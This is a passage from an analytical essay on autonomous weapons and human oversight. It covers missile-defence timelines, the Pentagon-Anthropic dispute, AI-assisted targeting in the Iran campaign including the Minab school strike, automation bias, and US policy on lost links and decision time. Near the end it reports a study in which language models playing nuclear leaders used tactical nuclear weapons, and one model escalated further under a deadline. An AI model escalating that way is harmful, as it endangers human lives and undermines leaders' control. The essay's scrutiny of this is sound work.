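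Removing the person doesn't remove every bottleneck, though. Phalanx can shoot at only one missile at a time, and it carries about 20 seconds' worth of ammunition at its full rate of fire. If four missiles come within range together, it will probably miss some of them however fast its software is.

A laser has the same limit. Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026), in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, note that it must stay on one target for several seconds before moving to the next. If it needs 5 seconds per drone, it can destroy 12 a minute. If a person had to approve the next target while the laser was still burning the current one, it would destroy between 8 and 9 a minute. Full autonomy is then about 40% faster, a real gain but a much smaller one than in the ship's case.

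### Ninety seconds and a phone call

The argument from speed became part of a public dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic in 2026. Anthropic's contracts barred the military from using its model Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the company's rule on autonomous weapons would lead it to refuse to let Claude help stop a hypothetical hypersonic missile attack on the United States. According to Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, people familiar with the administration said Amodei answered that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack. An Anthropic spokesman called this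 "patently false" and said that every version of the contract language the company proposed would have allowed missile defence.

The accounts also differ on the date and the type of missile. Albergotti places the exchange in early December 2025. *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic*, a Washington Post story that ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer, places it in January and makes the weapon an intercontinental ballistic missile, but treats it as the same meeting. The type of missile matters because an intercontinental missile spends 20 to 30 minutes coasting through space, which might leave time for a phone call, though making one would be a bad idea.

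Michael gave his own version to Pirate Wires (2026) in March. He said he had described a barrage of hypersonic missiles with 90 seconds to act, and Anthropic had replied that this might be an exception, "but just call me every time something happens". He said 20 people in the room could confirm it. On the All-In podcast that week, he described the negotiations a little differently. SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* reports him saying that Anthropic agreed to an exception for the hypersonic missile and then to another for a drone swarm, with no mention of a phone call.

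Nobody has published a recording or minutes, so we can't know what Amodei answered. But both Michael and Anthropic say the company was willing to make an exception for missile defence, so missile speed did not cause the disagreement. Michael objected to working by exceptions at all, because he could not predict what the military would use AI for over the next 20 years. That is a reasonable concern about contracts, but it does not depend on how quickly missiles arrive.

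Anthropic's main objection was about reliability and had little to do with speed. Amodei wrote that frontier AI systems are "not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", according to Fortune (2026). Someone can believe that and still accept automatic missile defence, because a mistake there is less likely to kill anyone and the alternative may be to let the missile land.

It is also unclear how much missile defence needs a model like Claude. Phalanx has fired automatically since 1980 without one. Michael told Pirate Wires that AI could distinguish a warhead from a decoy and choose which weapon to use. Both tasks are hard, and older software may do them badly, but neither necessarily requires a model like Claude.

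In March the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk and cut it off from defence work. A federal appeals court upheld the decision by two votes to one on 25 September. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the court found the company had lost the work for refusing a contract term that the Pentagon considered essential. The ruling therefore doesn't settle whether missile defence needs autonomy. Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

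### Where could the 90 seconds come from?

Michael used the 90-second case to argue for AI in Golden Dome, the missile shield that President Trump ordered in January 2025 and that is supposed to include interceptors in orbit. A missile from China can't complete its whole flight in 90 seconds. At five times the speed of sound, or about 1.5 km/s, it would need almost two hours to cover 10,000 km, and at 6 km/s it would still need 28 minutes.

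A missile attack could leave only the time remaining after a late detection for a human decision. A ground radar detects a glider at 40 km altitude from about 840 km away, and at 6 km/s the glider covers that distance in 140 seconds. Satellites that detect the launch would give much more warning.

A human might have to decide while there is still time to hit the missile from orbit during its boost phase, when its engine is still burning. Lamb, who chaired a 2025 American Physical Society study of missile defence, says detecting the launch takes 30 seconds, computing a first trajectory takes 15, and working out what kind of rocket it is and whether it is attacking takes another 30. The interceptor then needs 45 to 75 seconds to reach it. By his figures, a North Korean Hwasong-18 has to burn for 158 seconds to reach Seattle and 137 seconds to reach Fairbanks, Alaska.

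| Target of the missile | Engine burns for | Left after 75 s of detection and tracking | Left for a decision if the interceptor takes 45 s | Left if it takes 75 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | 158 s | 83 s | 38 s | 8 s |
| Fairbanks | 137 s | 62 s | 17 s | None |
| A US city, from a submarine nearby | 100 s | 25 s | None | None |

In some of these cases a person could approve a shot, but only if already at a console with the authority to fire. In the others, the interceptor would arrive too late even if a machine decided instantly. An attacker can also leave less time by using missiles that burn out faster. Lamb cites American designs from the 1980s that would have burned for 60 seconds or less, less than the time his timetable allows for detection and tracking.

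Michael told Pirate Wires that it is impractical to put people in space to see, target and shoot at a missile within 90 seconds. But the operator can be on the ground, because a command reaches a satellite in low orbit in a fraction of a second if the link is up. The short time available is therefore a better argument for autonomy than the difficulty of putting people in orbit.

### What Golden Dome's managers said in September

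General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, described its command system at a conference on 14 September 2026. According to Gopalaswamy and Dant, he said the system can be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime, with increasing automation as the threat accelerates. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* reports that senior military leaders see a key role for AI in the command system.

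Guetlein's plan keeps people in control when there is time, and it resembles how crews already use Aegis. It is more moderate than some experts had asked for. Former Pentagon official Lisa Porter argued that Golden Dome must make decisions without human input (Sherman 2025, *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says*).

Gopalaswamy and Dant, who support Golden Dome, point out that his description doesn't say who decides that the threat has accelerated. The programme's priorities make this a hard problem. According to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), Guetlein said three days after the conference that Golden Dome would first defend against attacks by rogue states and against "decapitation", a surprise attack on the country's leaders. A surprise attack begins in peacetime, when a person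 has to approve every shot. Somebody would have to change the mode within the first seconds or minutes, and the missiles might be aimed at the people with the authority to do it. The alternatives are to delegate that authority to officers elsewhere or to let software change the mode, but if software could change it, peacetime control would not be fully human.

There is little public information about how the programme will solve this. Its first large tests, in the summer of 2026, checked software and the connections between sensors and weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026). Gopalaswamy and Dant searched the contracts awarded so far and found none for the rules that would connect a detection to a shot. They work in the industry that would like to sell such rules, but the gap still seems important. The first stage of Golden Dome is due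 in 2028.

One proposed model is Israel's rocket warning system, which sends alerts within seconds of a radar detection. No one has to approve each alert, because officials wrote the rules in advance and have practised them in thousands of real launches. This is good evidence that rules written in advance can work. But a mistaken interception could destroy another country's rocket, which is a more serious error than sending people to a shelter unnecessarily.

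### How far does the argument from speed reach?

Warning times vary too much for one argument about speed to cover every missile attack. A ship may have half a minute to respond to a cruise missile. A defence against an intercontinental missile has 2 to 5 minutes while the engine burns, 20 to 30 minutes while the warhead coasts, and less than a minute as it comes down. A Shahed drone flying 500 km at 180 km/h is in the air for almost three hours. Speed can hardly justify automating the decision to shoot down one Shahed, although a few hundred at once might still overwhelm the people approving each shot.

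The argument for autonomy is strongest when a ship defends itself against missiles at sea. The missiles carry nobody, few people are nearby, and very few harmless objects fly toward a warship at 1,000 m/s a few metres above the water. The missile's speed removes the time to think, but it also helps to identify the missile as a target. By contrast, an attacking drone over a town moves slowly among many things that resemble its target. Over land, even a successful interception can drop debris on people, and slow targets are easier to confuse with aircraft.

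Michael told the All-In podcast that an automatic counterattack would carry little risk because it would happen in space and target only "something that's trying to get you", SecurityWeek reports. That seems right for a warhead already on its way to an American city, but in the boost phase the system first has to establish that the rocket is aimed at the United States. It could be a test missile or a space launch, possibly with a crew aboard. Lamb warns that squeezing these decisions into tens of seconds would require a lot of automation and raise the risk of an accidental nuclear war. He is a firm critic of Golden Dome and doubts that the interceptors would work, but this objection is more serious if they do.

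### Which decisions are left?

As missiles get faster, the crew first loses the time to approve each shot separately, and so no longer looks at each target. With even less time, it also cannot choose which missile to engage first or which weapon to use. It often keeps a weaker form of veto. In the example with missiles at 300 m/s, a crew that approves the whole salvo has 65 seconds left in which it could order the ship to cease fire. It can stop every shot with one action, but to stop only the shot at the airliner, someone has to notice the airliner. With missiles at 1,000 m/s, the crew has one second left, which is too little for the veto to be of much practical use.

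People still decide where to send the ship, what the machine may treat as a threat, and when to switch automatic mode on and off. They can make these decisions slowly and with advice, and can test the rules against recorded radar tracks. In *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, Cowen and Williams (2021) ask whether controlling the machine's plan might work better than being able to start and stop the machine when time is short, but they leave the question open. At least when a person has only one second to veto, human effort is clearly better spent on the plan.

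The response to the attacker also remains a human decision, since shooting down a missile doesn't require an immediate counterstrike. A senior defence official told the Washington Post that Pentagon policy still keeps a human in the loop for every decision about using nuclear weapons.

The decision to switch on automatic mode can matter more than any approval given during an attack. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two Exocet missiles at the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. The ship's Phalanx gun was in standby mode and never fired. The missiles took a minute or two to arrive, but the crew had known about the jet for most of an hour.

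## Does the argument from speed also hold for attacks on the ground?

A ship's crew can't change how long it has to stop an incoming missile, but a commander attacking targets on the ground sets most of his own deadlines, because he chooses the day, the number of targets and how long his staff may spend on each. An officer may have only two minutes to check a target because it is about to drive away, or because a commander has asked for a thousand strikes by midnight.

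In some ground attacks, the enemy's movements limit how long the attacker has to act. Artillery gives away its position when it fires, so a crew trying to hit it may have only a few minutes before the guns move. An attack on a naval base can wait, because the base stays where it is.

### The case for speed

David Petraeus, a retired general who once led American forces in the Middle East, makes one of the strongest claims for speed in *The autonomous battlefield and why the U.S. military isn’t ready for it*, written with Flanagan. They predict that machines will form units as large as a battalion and coordinate without human intervention. They conclude that "the side that waits for human approval before acting will lose", because machines carry out missions faster than any human can and jamming cuts them off from their operators.

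The argument from speed rests on the OODA loop, a model of combat that the American fighter pilot John Boyd developed. Each side observes what is happening, orients itself by working out what that means, decides, acts and starts again. If one side needs 10 minutes for this and the other needs 30, the faster side can change the situation three times in the time the slower side takes to respond once.

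AI helps most with observing and orienting. Joseph Votel, who led US Central Command from 2016 to 2019, said in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* that his command often left information unused because it had too few analysts. An army can therefore speed up much of the loop and still have a person approve each strike. How much the wait for approval matters depends on how long the target stays put.

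Suppose a missile launcher is equally likely to drive off in any minute and stays for 20 minutes on average. The chance that it is still there after *t* minutes is e^(−t/20). Cutting the time from detection to impact from 30 minutes to 10 raises that chance from 22% to 61%. If a person then spends one more minute checking the target, the chance falls to 58%, a loss of about one hit in twenty. The same formula gives the loss for other targets, with their average stay in place of the 20 minutes.

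| How long the target stays, on average | Hits lost to a one-minute check | Hits lost to a ten-minute check |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 18% | 86% |
| 20 minutes | 5% | 39% |
| 2 hours | 1% | 8% |
| A building | None | None |

The warning about waiting is therefore serious for targets that stay in place for only five minutes, but it doesn't apply to buildings. Even when a target moves, a force can often take time to confirm it without losing it. A drone can follow the launcher until someone approves the attack, or the crew can fire first and confirm the target while the weapon is in the air. Both methods need a control link, so jamming leaves less time to decide.

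The war in Ukraine hasn't yet tested Petraeus and Flanagan's forecast, because both armies still have an operator choose the target in nearly all attacks. According to Hvylya's *Petraeus Reveals the Real Autonomous Warfare Problem Hiding Behind the Drone Hype*, they argue that the winners will be forces that redesign command around autonomous machines, not those that use them to do the same things faster. A commander who sets good limits in advance has already given human approval, so no one has to wait for it.

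### A thousand targets in a day

The United States chose a very fast pace when it attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, hitting about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Central Command, called the effort nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026).

Central Command ran much of this through the Maven Smart System, software from the American company Palantir. Maven combined radar signals, intercepted communications, and satellite and drone images into one picture of the battlefield. It also identified the unit best placed to strike each target and proposed weapons and directions of attack, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports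 that Anthropic's model Claude ran inside Maven and helped generate and rank the first day's targets. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said staff had previously done this work in eight or nine separate systems, moving detections around by hand (quoted by KTVZ).

| Period | Targets or strikes | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | About 1,000 targets | 86 seconds |
| First 96 hours | More than 2,000 targets | Just under 3 minutes |
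| 38 days | 13,000 strikes | About 4 minutes |
| What Project Maven says it can now do in a day | 5,000 targets | 17 seconds |

The 96-hour figure comes from a sworn declaration by Stanley, and the last two figures come from Kane and Chaudhry. After the first day, the pace fell to roughly a third, about 330 a day. The first day was therefore exceptional, probably because the staff had a long list of targets ready and wanted surprise. Surprise makes military sense because launchers and commanders scatter after the first explosion and surviving air defences can shoot back, but this reason applies to only some of the thousand targets.

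Many people work in parallel, so these intervals don't measure how long anyone looked at a target. If 40 officers had split the first day's targets and each worked for 12 hours, they would have had 29 minutes per target. At 5,000 targets a day, they would have less than 6 minutes.

Officially, people approved everything. Newswav's *Congress calls for oversight following reports US military is using AI* quotes a video in which Cooper said, "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Nothing in the public evidence contradicts him. Commanders used Maven for advice, and people decided where to send the weapons.

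### The school in Minab

On that first day, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the town of Minab. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media put the toll higher, at 168 children and 14 adults. The Pentagon has not released its investigation, so the account that follows comes mostly from unnamed officials.

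They agree that the target data was old. The school stood on land that had belonged to a military compound, and American databases still listed the site as military. By 2017 walls separated the school from the neighbouring base, and a 2018 satellite image showed a football pitch and playground markings. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a tool that wasn't connected to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on the Los Angeles Times.

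Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reported for CNN that commanders had another warning, because databases marked the intelligence on potential Iranian targets as severely out of date. Two sources said senior commanders bypassed those warnings for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. This fits with the lost note from 2019. The people who approved the strike may not have known that the building was a school, but they could have known that nobody had checked it for years.

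AI's role in the strike is less clear. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, who blame the analysts who built the target lists. They think AI would probably have noticed the small changes in satellite images that the analysts missed. In September, a Bloomberg investigation gave AI a larger role. Erfan (2026) summarises it in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, but that headline goes too far, since the officials listed over-reliance on AI as one of several causes. With Maven, staff built and vetted target lists in minutes rather than hours. Some of them reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence, which it didn't do for Minab. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software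 was at fault.

Both accounts can be right. The error was in the database years before anyone used AI to plan this war. But if the reports are correct, Maven helped remove the hours in which somebody might have caught it, and people who should have checked were reassured because Maven flagged no problem.

The school is also a very poor example of a target that had to be struck quickly. Neither it nor the naval base next door was going to move, so a check would have taken staff time without causing any strike to miss. Much of that time was available before the war. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions, and it is hard to argue that getting an up-to-date satellite image of a fixed target wasn't feasible.

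Central Command has since changed its procedures. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports dozens of changes to Maven, which can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. Maven still can't correct the official database by itself.

### When approval becomes a formality

On 16 September 2026, witnesses told a hearing of Congress's Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports their concern that AI is doing more to identify and recommend targets while leaving people less time to intervene. The commission's hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses from human rights groups, research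 institutes and a university. They were critics and outside experts, with none from the Pentagon or Palantir, but their point can still be checked with simple arithmetic.

Speed made review harder, but the Pentagon had also chosen to employ fewer reviewers. Before the war, it had cut Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, according to Erfan's summary. One person reviewing targets for all of the first 24 hours would have had 86 seconds per target, while ten people working 12 hours each would have had about 7 minutes. Nobody from the team reviewed the Minab site.

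In an earlier report about Gaza, published in +972 Magazine in April 2024, Yuval Abraham wrote that when an AI system called Lavender marked someone as a militant, Israeli officers often spent about 20 seconds on the case before approving the target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. His sources said they knew that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify militants and said that analysts had to check each target independently. If Abraham's sources are right, the officers' check would have caught almost none of the system's errors, since nearly all the people wrongly marked would also have been men.

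An officer's approval can change the outcome only if the officer has information that the machine's recommendation doesn't already contain, enough time to use it, and permission to say no. An officer who looks at the same seven-year-old image as everyone else will approve the target whether the review takes two seconds or twenty minutes. More time would have helped in Minab only if somebody had used it to get a newer image.

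### Do people follow bad advice from a machine?

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking, makes this worse. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested it in an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. After answering, some received advice from a human analyst or an AI and could change their answers.

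People who knew the least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust the machine. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Task difficulty and self-confidence also affected people's responses. The participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, so we can't infer from the experiment how often a trained officer would defer to the machine. The results do suggest that a short introduction to AI might be worse than no introduction at all.

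Colin Holbrook and colleagues found a larger effect in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). Participants saw a quick series of pictures of allies and enemies, then decided whether to fire a simulated drone's missile at one of them. A robot then gave a randomly chosen opinion. When the robot disagreed, participants changed their decision about two-thirds of the time, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, the same as guessing. The task was deliberately uncertain, so participants who doubted their memory had some reason to listen to a second opinion, though nobody had given them a good reason to think that the robot knew better.

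Both experiments tested for what psychologists call errors of commission, in which people follow bad advice. In errors of omission, people miss a problem because the machine did not warn them. The staff who reportedly expected Maven to flag stale data made an error of omission. This kind may be harder to prevent, because an officer can learn to question a recommendation but has nothing to question when no warning appears. A test with serving targeting staff, real databases and a few planted errors would be more useful than either experiment.

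Operational records may not supply the missing evidence. When asked about civilian deaths in American strikes in Iraq in 2024, the Pentagon said it could not determine whether AI had been involved, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*. Without records of when AI was used, no one can compare the errors of staff who had its help with the errors of staff who did not.

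According to older figures, an analyst who always agreed with Maven would have done worse than one who ignored it. Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in bad weather or poor visibility, while human analysts were correct 84% of the time. Air Force Times takes these figures from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, and current software is probably much better.

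Horowitz is most worried about senior leaders. He told Schneider that procedures, training and incentives restrain troops in the field but don't necessarily apply to the people above them, who may trust a dashboard such as Maven too much. Modern models could increase that trust because they give recommendations in fluent prose with exact coordinates, as Kane and Chaudhry point out. The Pentagon now requires its staff to adopt new frontier models within 30 days of release, which leaves little time to find out where the models fail. Kane and Chaudhry warn that operators will learn to distrust and bypass models if nobody has identified their failures. A rushed deployment could therefore lose some of the speed it was supposed to gain.

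### Two fast forces

Only one side can be faster than its enemy. If both cut their cycle from 30 minutes to 10, each will hit more moving targets, but neither will gain a speed advantage. *Automation and the Future of Command and Control* describes the end point as "hyperwar", in which both sides respond so quickly that the loop includes almost no human decisions.

Leaders might then be unable to stop a fight that nobody intended. Suppose two automated forces patrol the same stretch of sea and one mistakes a manoeuvre for an attack. If each exchange of fire takes 10 seconds and the two governments need 15 minutes to find out what is happening and order a halt, the machines will have exchanged fire 90 times by then, and each government may have real losses to avenge.

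Horowitz set out an early version of this worry in *When Speed Kills* (2019). He added that the danger begins before any fighting starts, because a government that expects to lose quickly has a reason to strike first or to delegate more to its machines than it would like. This argument is stronger than the one about accidents alone, because it applies even to weapons that work perfectly.

RAND, an American think tank, tested the idea in a wargame that Yuna Wong and colleagues described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). The players fought through a crisis in East Asia in which both sides had many autonomous weapons. The speed of those weapons led to escalation that the players had not intended. One game with invented weapons can show how such escalation might happen, but not how likely it is.

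In a more recent study, *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. In 20 of 21 games, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon. One model, GPT-5.2, was restrained in open-ended games but escalated much further when the game had a deadline. This is worrying for anyone who plans to take strategic advice from a model under time pressure. It is weaker evidence about two drone fleets, because Payne tested the models' judgement, not their reaction speed, and no lives depended on the outcome.

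Fast machines have already reacted to each other in financial markets. On 6 May 2010, automated trading helped to push the main American share index down by about 9%, much of it within minutes, before prices recovered. A five-second pause in one futures market helped to stop the fall. Scharre, the former Pentagon official, points out in *Army of None* that an exchange can halt trading for everyone, but nobody has that power over two armies. The armies could agree on such a pause in advance, although each would have to trust that the other's machines would stop.

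A good reply to the escalation argument is that faster information can give leaders more time. If a government has 30 minutes to respond to a warning and its analysts need 20 to work out whether the warning is real, the leaders have 10 minutes to decide. If AI cuts the analysis to 5 minutes, they have 25. They might use the extra time to call the other side or wait for a second sensor, so the response would be no faster than before.

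Whether this happens depends on what leaders do with the time. In the first days of the Iran campaign, the staff seem to have used the hours that Maven saved mainly to hit more targets. The changes after Minab use some of that time to check targets, but commanders will still be tempted to hit more of them. In *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, published by Defense One in June, Tucker (2026) described the next tool on offer. A commander who gets new options in seconds will have to decide how many minutes to spend on each.

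## What do the rules say about lost links and short warning times?

American policy leaves that choice to the commander. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, sets no minimum time for a human decision, and since 2023 it has had no separate rule for a weapon that loses its link.

### The rule that disappeared

The original 2012 version of the Department of Defense's directive had a rule on lost links for semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms, such as armed drones. If communications failed or got worse, the weapon was not to select and engage any target that an authorised operator had not already selected. If an operator had selected a truck, for example, the drone could still hit it after losing its link, but could not choose another target itself.

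The 2023 text leaves this out. The omission has a limited practical effect because neither version bans drones that choose their own targets. The directive prohibits no type of autonomous weapon, as War on the Rocks points out. Under the 2012 rules, a drone designed to pick a new target when jammed did not count as semi-autonomous, so three senior officials had to approve it before development and again before fielding. Under the current rules, a semi-autonomous weapon avoids that review only if it has no mode intended to make it work as an autonomous weapon. Selecting its own targets when the link fails would be such a mode.

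However, the word "intended" does not cover accidental switches of target. Suppose a jammed drone is tracking a truck, loses sight of it behind a barn, and follows a tractor that comes out the other side. The 2012 rule required designers to prevent this. The 2023 version treats it as a failure, lists jamming among the possible causes, and requires designers to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. This requirement is weaker but probably more realistic, since no designer could guarantee that a tracker would never switch targets.

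The closest thing to a current rule for jammed weapons is a clause requiring a weapon to complete its attack within a time, an area and other constraints that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input". A jammed weapon can't obtain input, so it has to stop if it can't complete the attack within those limits.

But losing the link does not by itself trigger this clause. Suppose a commander sends an approved autonomous drone to attack tanks in a valley for 20 minutes, and jamming cuts the link after five. The drone is allowed to continue, but if the tank it is chasing leaves the valley, it has to break off. The 2012 version of the clause mentioned only time. The 2023 version added the area limit, which Human Rights Watch welcomed.

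The directive doesn't specify how a weapon should end an attack, though a drone with a live warhead still has to land or crash somewhere after it breaks off. It also requires an ability to "disengage or deactivate" weapons that show unintended behaviour. Operators can't do this by radio when a drone is jammed, so the drone's own software would have to detect the unintended behaviour.

Human Rights Watch criticises the 2023 version for deleting a phrase about losing control of a weapon to unauthorised parties. A Pentagon official explained that the word "control" had raised questions about how it differs from "judgment". But another clause requires safeguards against unauthorised parties interfering with a weapon's operation. This seems to cover jamming as well as hijacking, so the new wording may be broader than the old on this point.

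### The exception for urgent defence

The rules explicitly provide for short warning times. Operator-supervised autonomous weapons can skip the senior review if they defend people against "time-critical or saturation attacks", meaning attacks that come too fast or in numbers too large for a person to approve each response. These weapons still need testing and a legal review. The 2023 version of the rules widened the exception in some ways and tightened it in one.

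| | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| What the weapon may defend | Bases and platforms with people on them | Also deployed drones and other vehicles or vessels without a crew |
| Where the weapon may be | At the base or on board the platform | Also elsewhere, connected by a network |
| What it may target | Anything except people | Only materiel, such as missiles and drones |

The Phalanx gun described earlier easily fits both versions. Defending a drone is a newer and odder case, because the 2023 exemption for it does not require a time-critical or saturation attack. Speed is the usual reason for letting a machine fire without approval, but the Department of Defense lets a weapon defending a drone skip senior review even if its operator has plenty of time. The operator must still supervise the weapon.

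Allowing a weapon to sit elsewhere on a network also makes it vulnerable to jamming. A sailor beside a Phalanx can switch it off by hand, but an operator supervising a launcher 30 km away needs a link. If jamming cuts that link during a salvo, nobody can supervise the launcher when it is most likely to fire. The exemption depends on how the military intends to use the weapon, so a network failure would not obviously cancel the exemption.

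Golden Dome's orbital interceptors may not qualify for the exception, which covers "local defense" of installations and platforms. A city is not obviously an installation, and shooting down a missile over Asia would be hard to call local. Unless the Pentagon interprets these terms very broadly, an autonomous mode for those interceptors would need senior approval.

It is hard to judge how much protection the review gives. According to Human Rights Watch, a Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the review for urgent military need. Congress now requires notice of any waiver and a yearly report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, so its members may know more than the public.

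### The overdue update

President Trump's memorandum NSPM-11, signed on 5 June 2026, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) still described the update as a future event on 24 July. The deadline passed on 3 September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version, though it may have issued one without announcing it. By law it must tell the congressional defence committees about any change within 30 days and explain the reasons.

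The memorandum gives little guidance on what the new text should contain. The update must support the "deliberate adoption" of AI that respects the chain of command, and it must fit the White House's broader policy of faster adoption, reliability and control. The public part has no instructions on lost links or minimum decision times. A classified annex was due by the same date.

One passage addresses a different way of losing a system by requiring agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on. SpaceX did something similar to Russian drones when it switched off their Starlink terminals. A contract can prohibit a supplier from doing this, but it doesn't protect against enemy jamming.

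### Would a five-second minimum help?

In April 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group in Washington, proposed that Congress require that a person have at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon makes a lethal attack. Commanders could waive the rule when a mission required it, if they notified Congress. Defensive systems that must respond without delay would be exempt, so the rule would not apply to a ship's defenses during a missile attack.

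The five-second delay would have little effect on attacks against ground targets. If a missile launcher stays in place for 20 minutes on average, waiting five seconds loses about 0.4% of hits. If it stays for only five minutes, the loss is still under 2%. One officer could give five seconds to each of 1,000 targets in 83 minutes. Project Maven's claimed current capacity of 5,000 targets a day would take about seven hours. The rule would therefore hardly slow the fastest targeting operation on record. This is a good argument that the military could accept the rule, but also a reason to doubt that it would change much.

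The group chose five seconds because, on its reading of the research, people need at least about three seconds to build even minimal awareness of a situation and gain little after seven. Its main source is a 2017 laboratory study of driving by Zhenji Lu, Xander Coster and Joost de Winter. They showed 34 people animated clips of traffic and asked them to reconstruct where the cars had been. People's accuracy in placing the cars stopped improving noticeably once the clips reached 7 to 12 seconds, but their judgments of the cars' speeds were still improving at 20 seconds.

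The study suggests that drivers need more than five seconds to say accurately where cars were on a road. Deciding whether to kill someone is harder, because an officer may also have to work out what a target is, such as whether a van is carrying soldiers.

Americans for Responsible Innovation concedes that five seconds is the lower end of what makes judgment possible and "not a guarantee of meaningful oversight". It also argues that when an operator has ten seconds or less, the difference between automatic and manual fire becomes meaningless. By that reasoning, a weapon could comply with the five-second rule and still leave its operator with no real control.

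Five seconds may be enough for a pilot who has been watching a truck for several minutes and only needs to check that no civilian car has pulled up, but not for someone who has just received the target from a computer. Israeli officers in Gaza reportedly made 20-second checks, and even those would have missed most of the errors.

One of the group's own examples shows that a lack of time is not always the problem. After a Patriot battery shot down a British jet in Iraq in 2003, the US Army kept its launchers on standby so that they could not fire until somebody took a deliberate step. Later in the same war, an officer ordered the launchers to "ready" only as a preparation, but the system was in automatic mode and shot down an American jet. The Army had added a human decision, but the officer either did not know or had forgotten that the order would let the system fire. A five-second pause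 would have helped only if somebody had realised that the system was about to shoot.

Jamming makes the rule harder to apply because it matters when the five seconds begin. If they come before lock-on, a pilot can use them while the link works, but the drone can then fly for another 11 or 72 seconds when no one can call it back. If they have to come just before impact, no jammed drone could comply. The worst version would let the drone wait five seconds for a veto that cannot reach it and then attack. Any law would need to rule this out explicitly, for example by counting only the time when a person can see the target and stop the weapon.

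A commander could use the waiver instead. Heavy jamming would be an obvious reason, and it occurs almost every day on a front like Ukraine's. The rule would then stop applying in the conditions where a person is least able to correct the weapon.

### The 2027 defence bill

On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill for 2027 that would put rules for autonomous weapons into law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a framework built on human judgment and ultimate human responsibility. The bill also largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the new technology.

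The bill does not explain what human judgment would involve, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. It would turn some of the directive's testing requirements into law and make the Pentagon report incidents involving autonomous weapons. If those reports recorded whether the link was working and how much time the operator had, Congress could see how often lost links and short warning times lead to mistakes.

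Two days before the vote, U.S. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, a separate bill on the design and safety of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. It went to the same committee. Congress had still not settled the defence act on 22 October, when the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged lawmakers to include strong limits in it.

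A law would have an advantage over the directive because it would be harder to undo. The Pentagon dropped its rule on lost links by rewriting its own policy, but Congress would have to vote to drop a rule in a statute.

### Limits that work without a link

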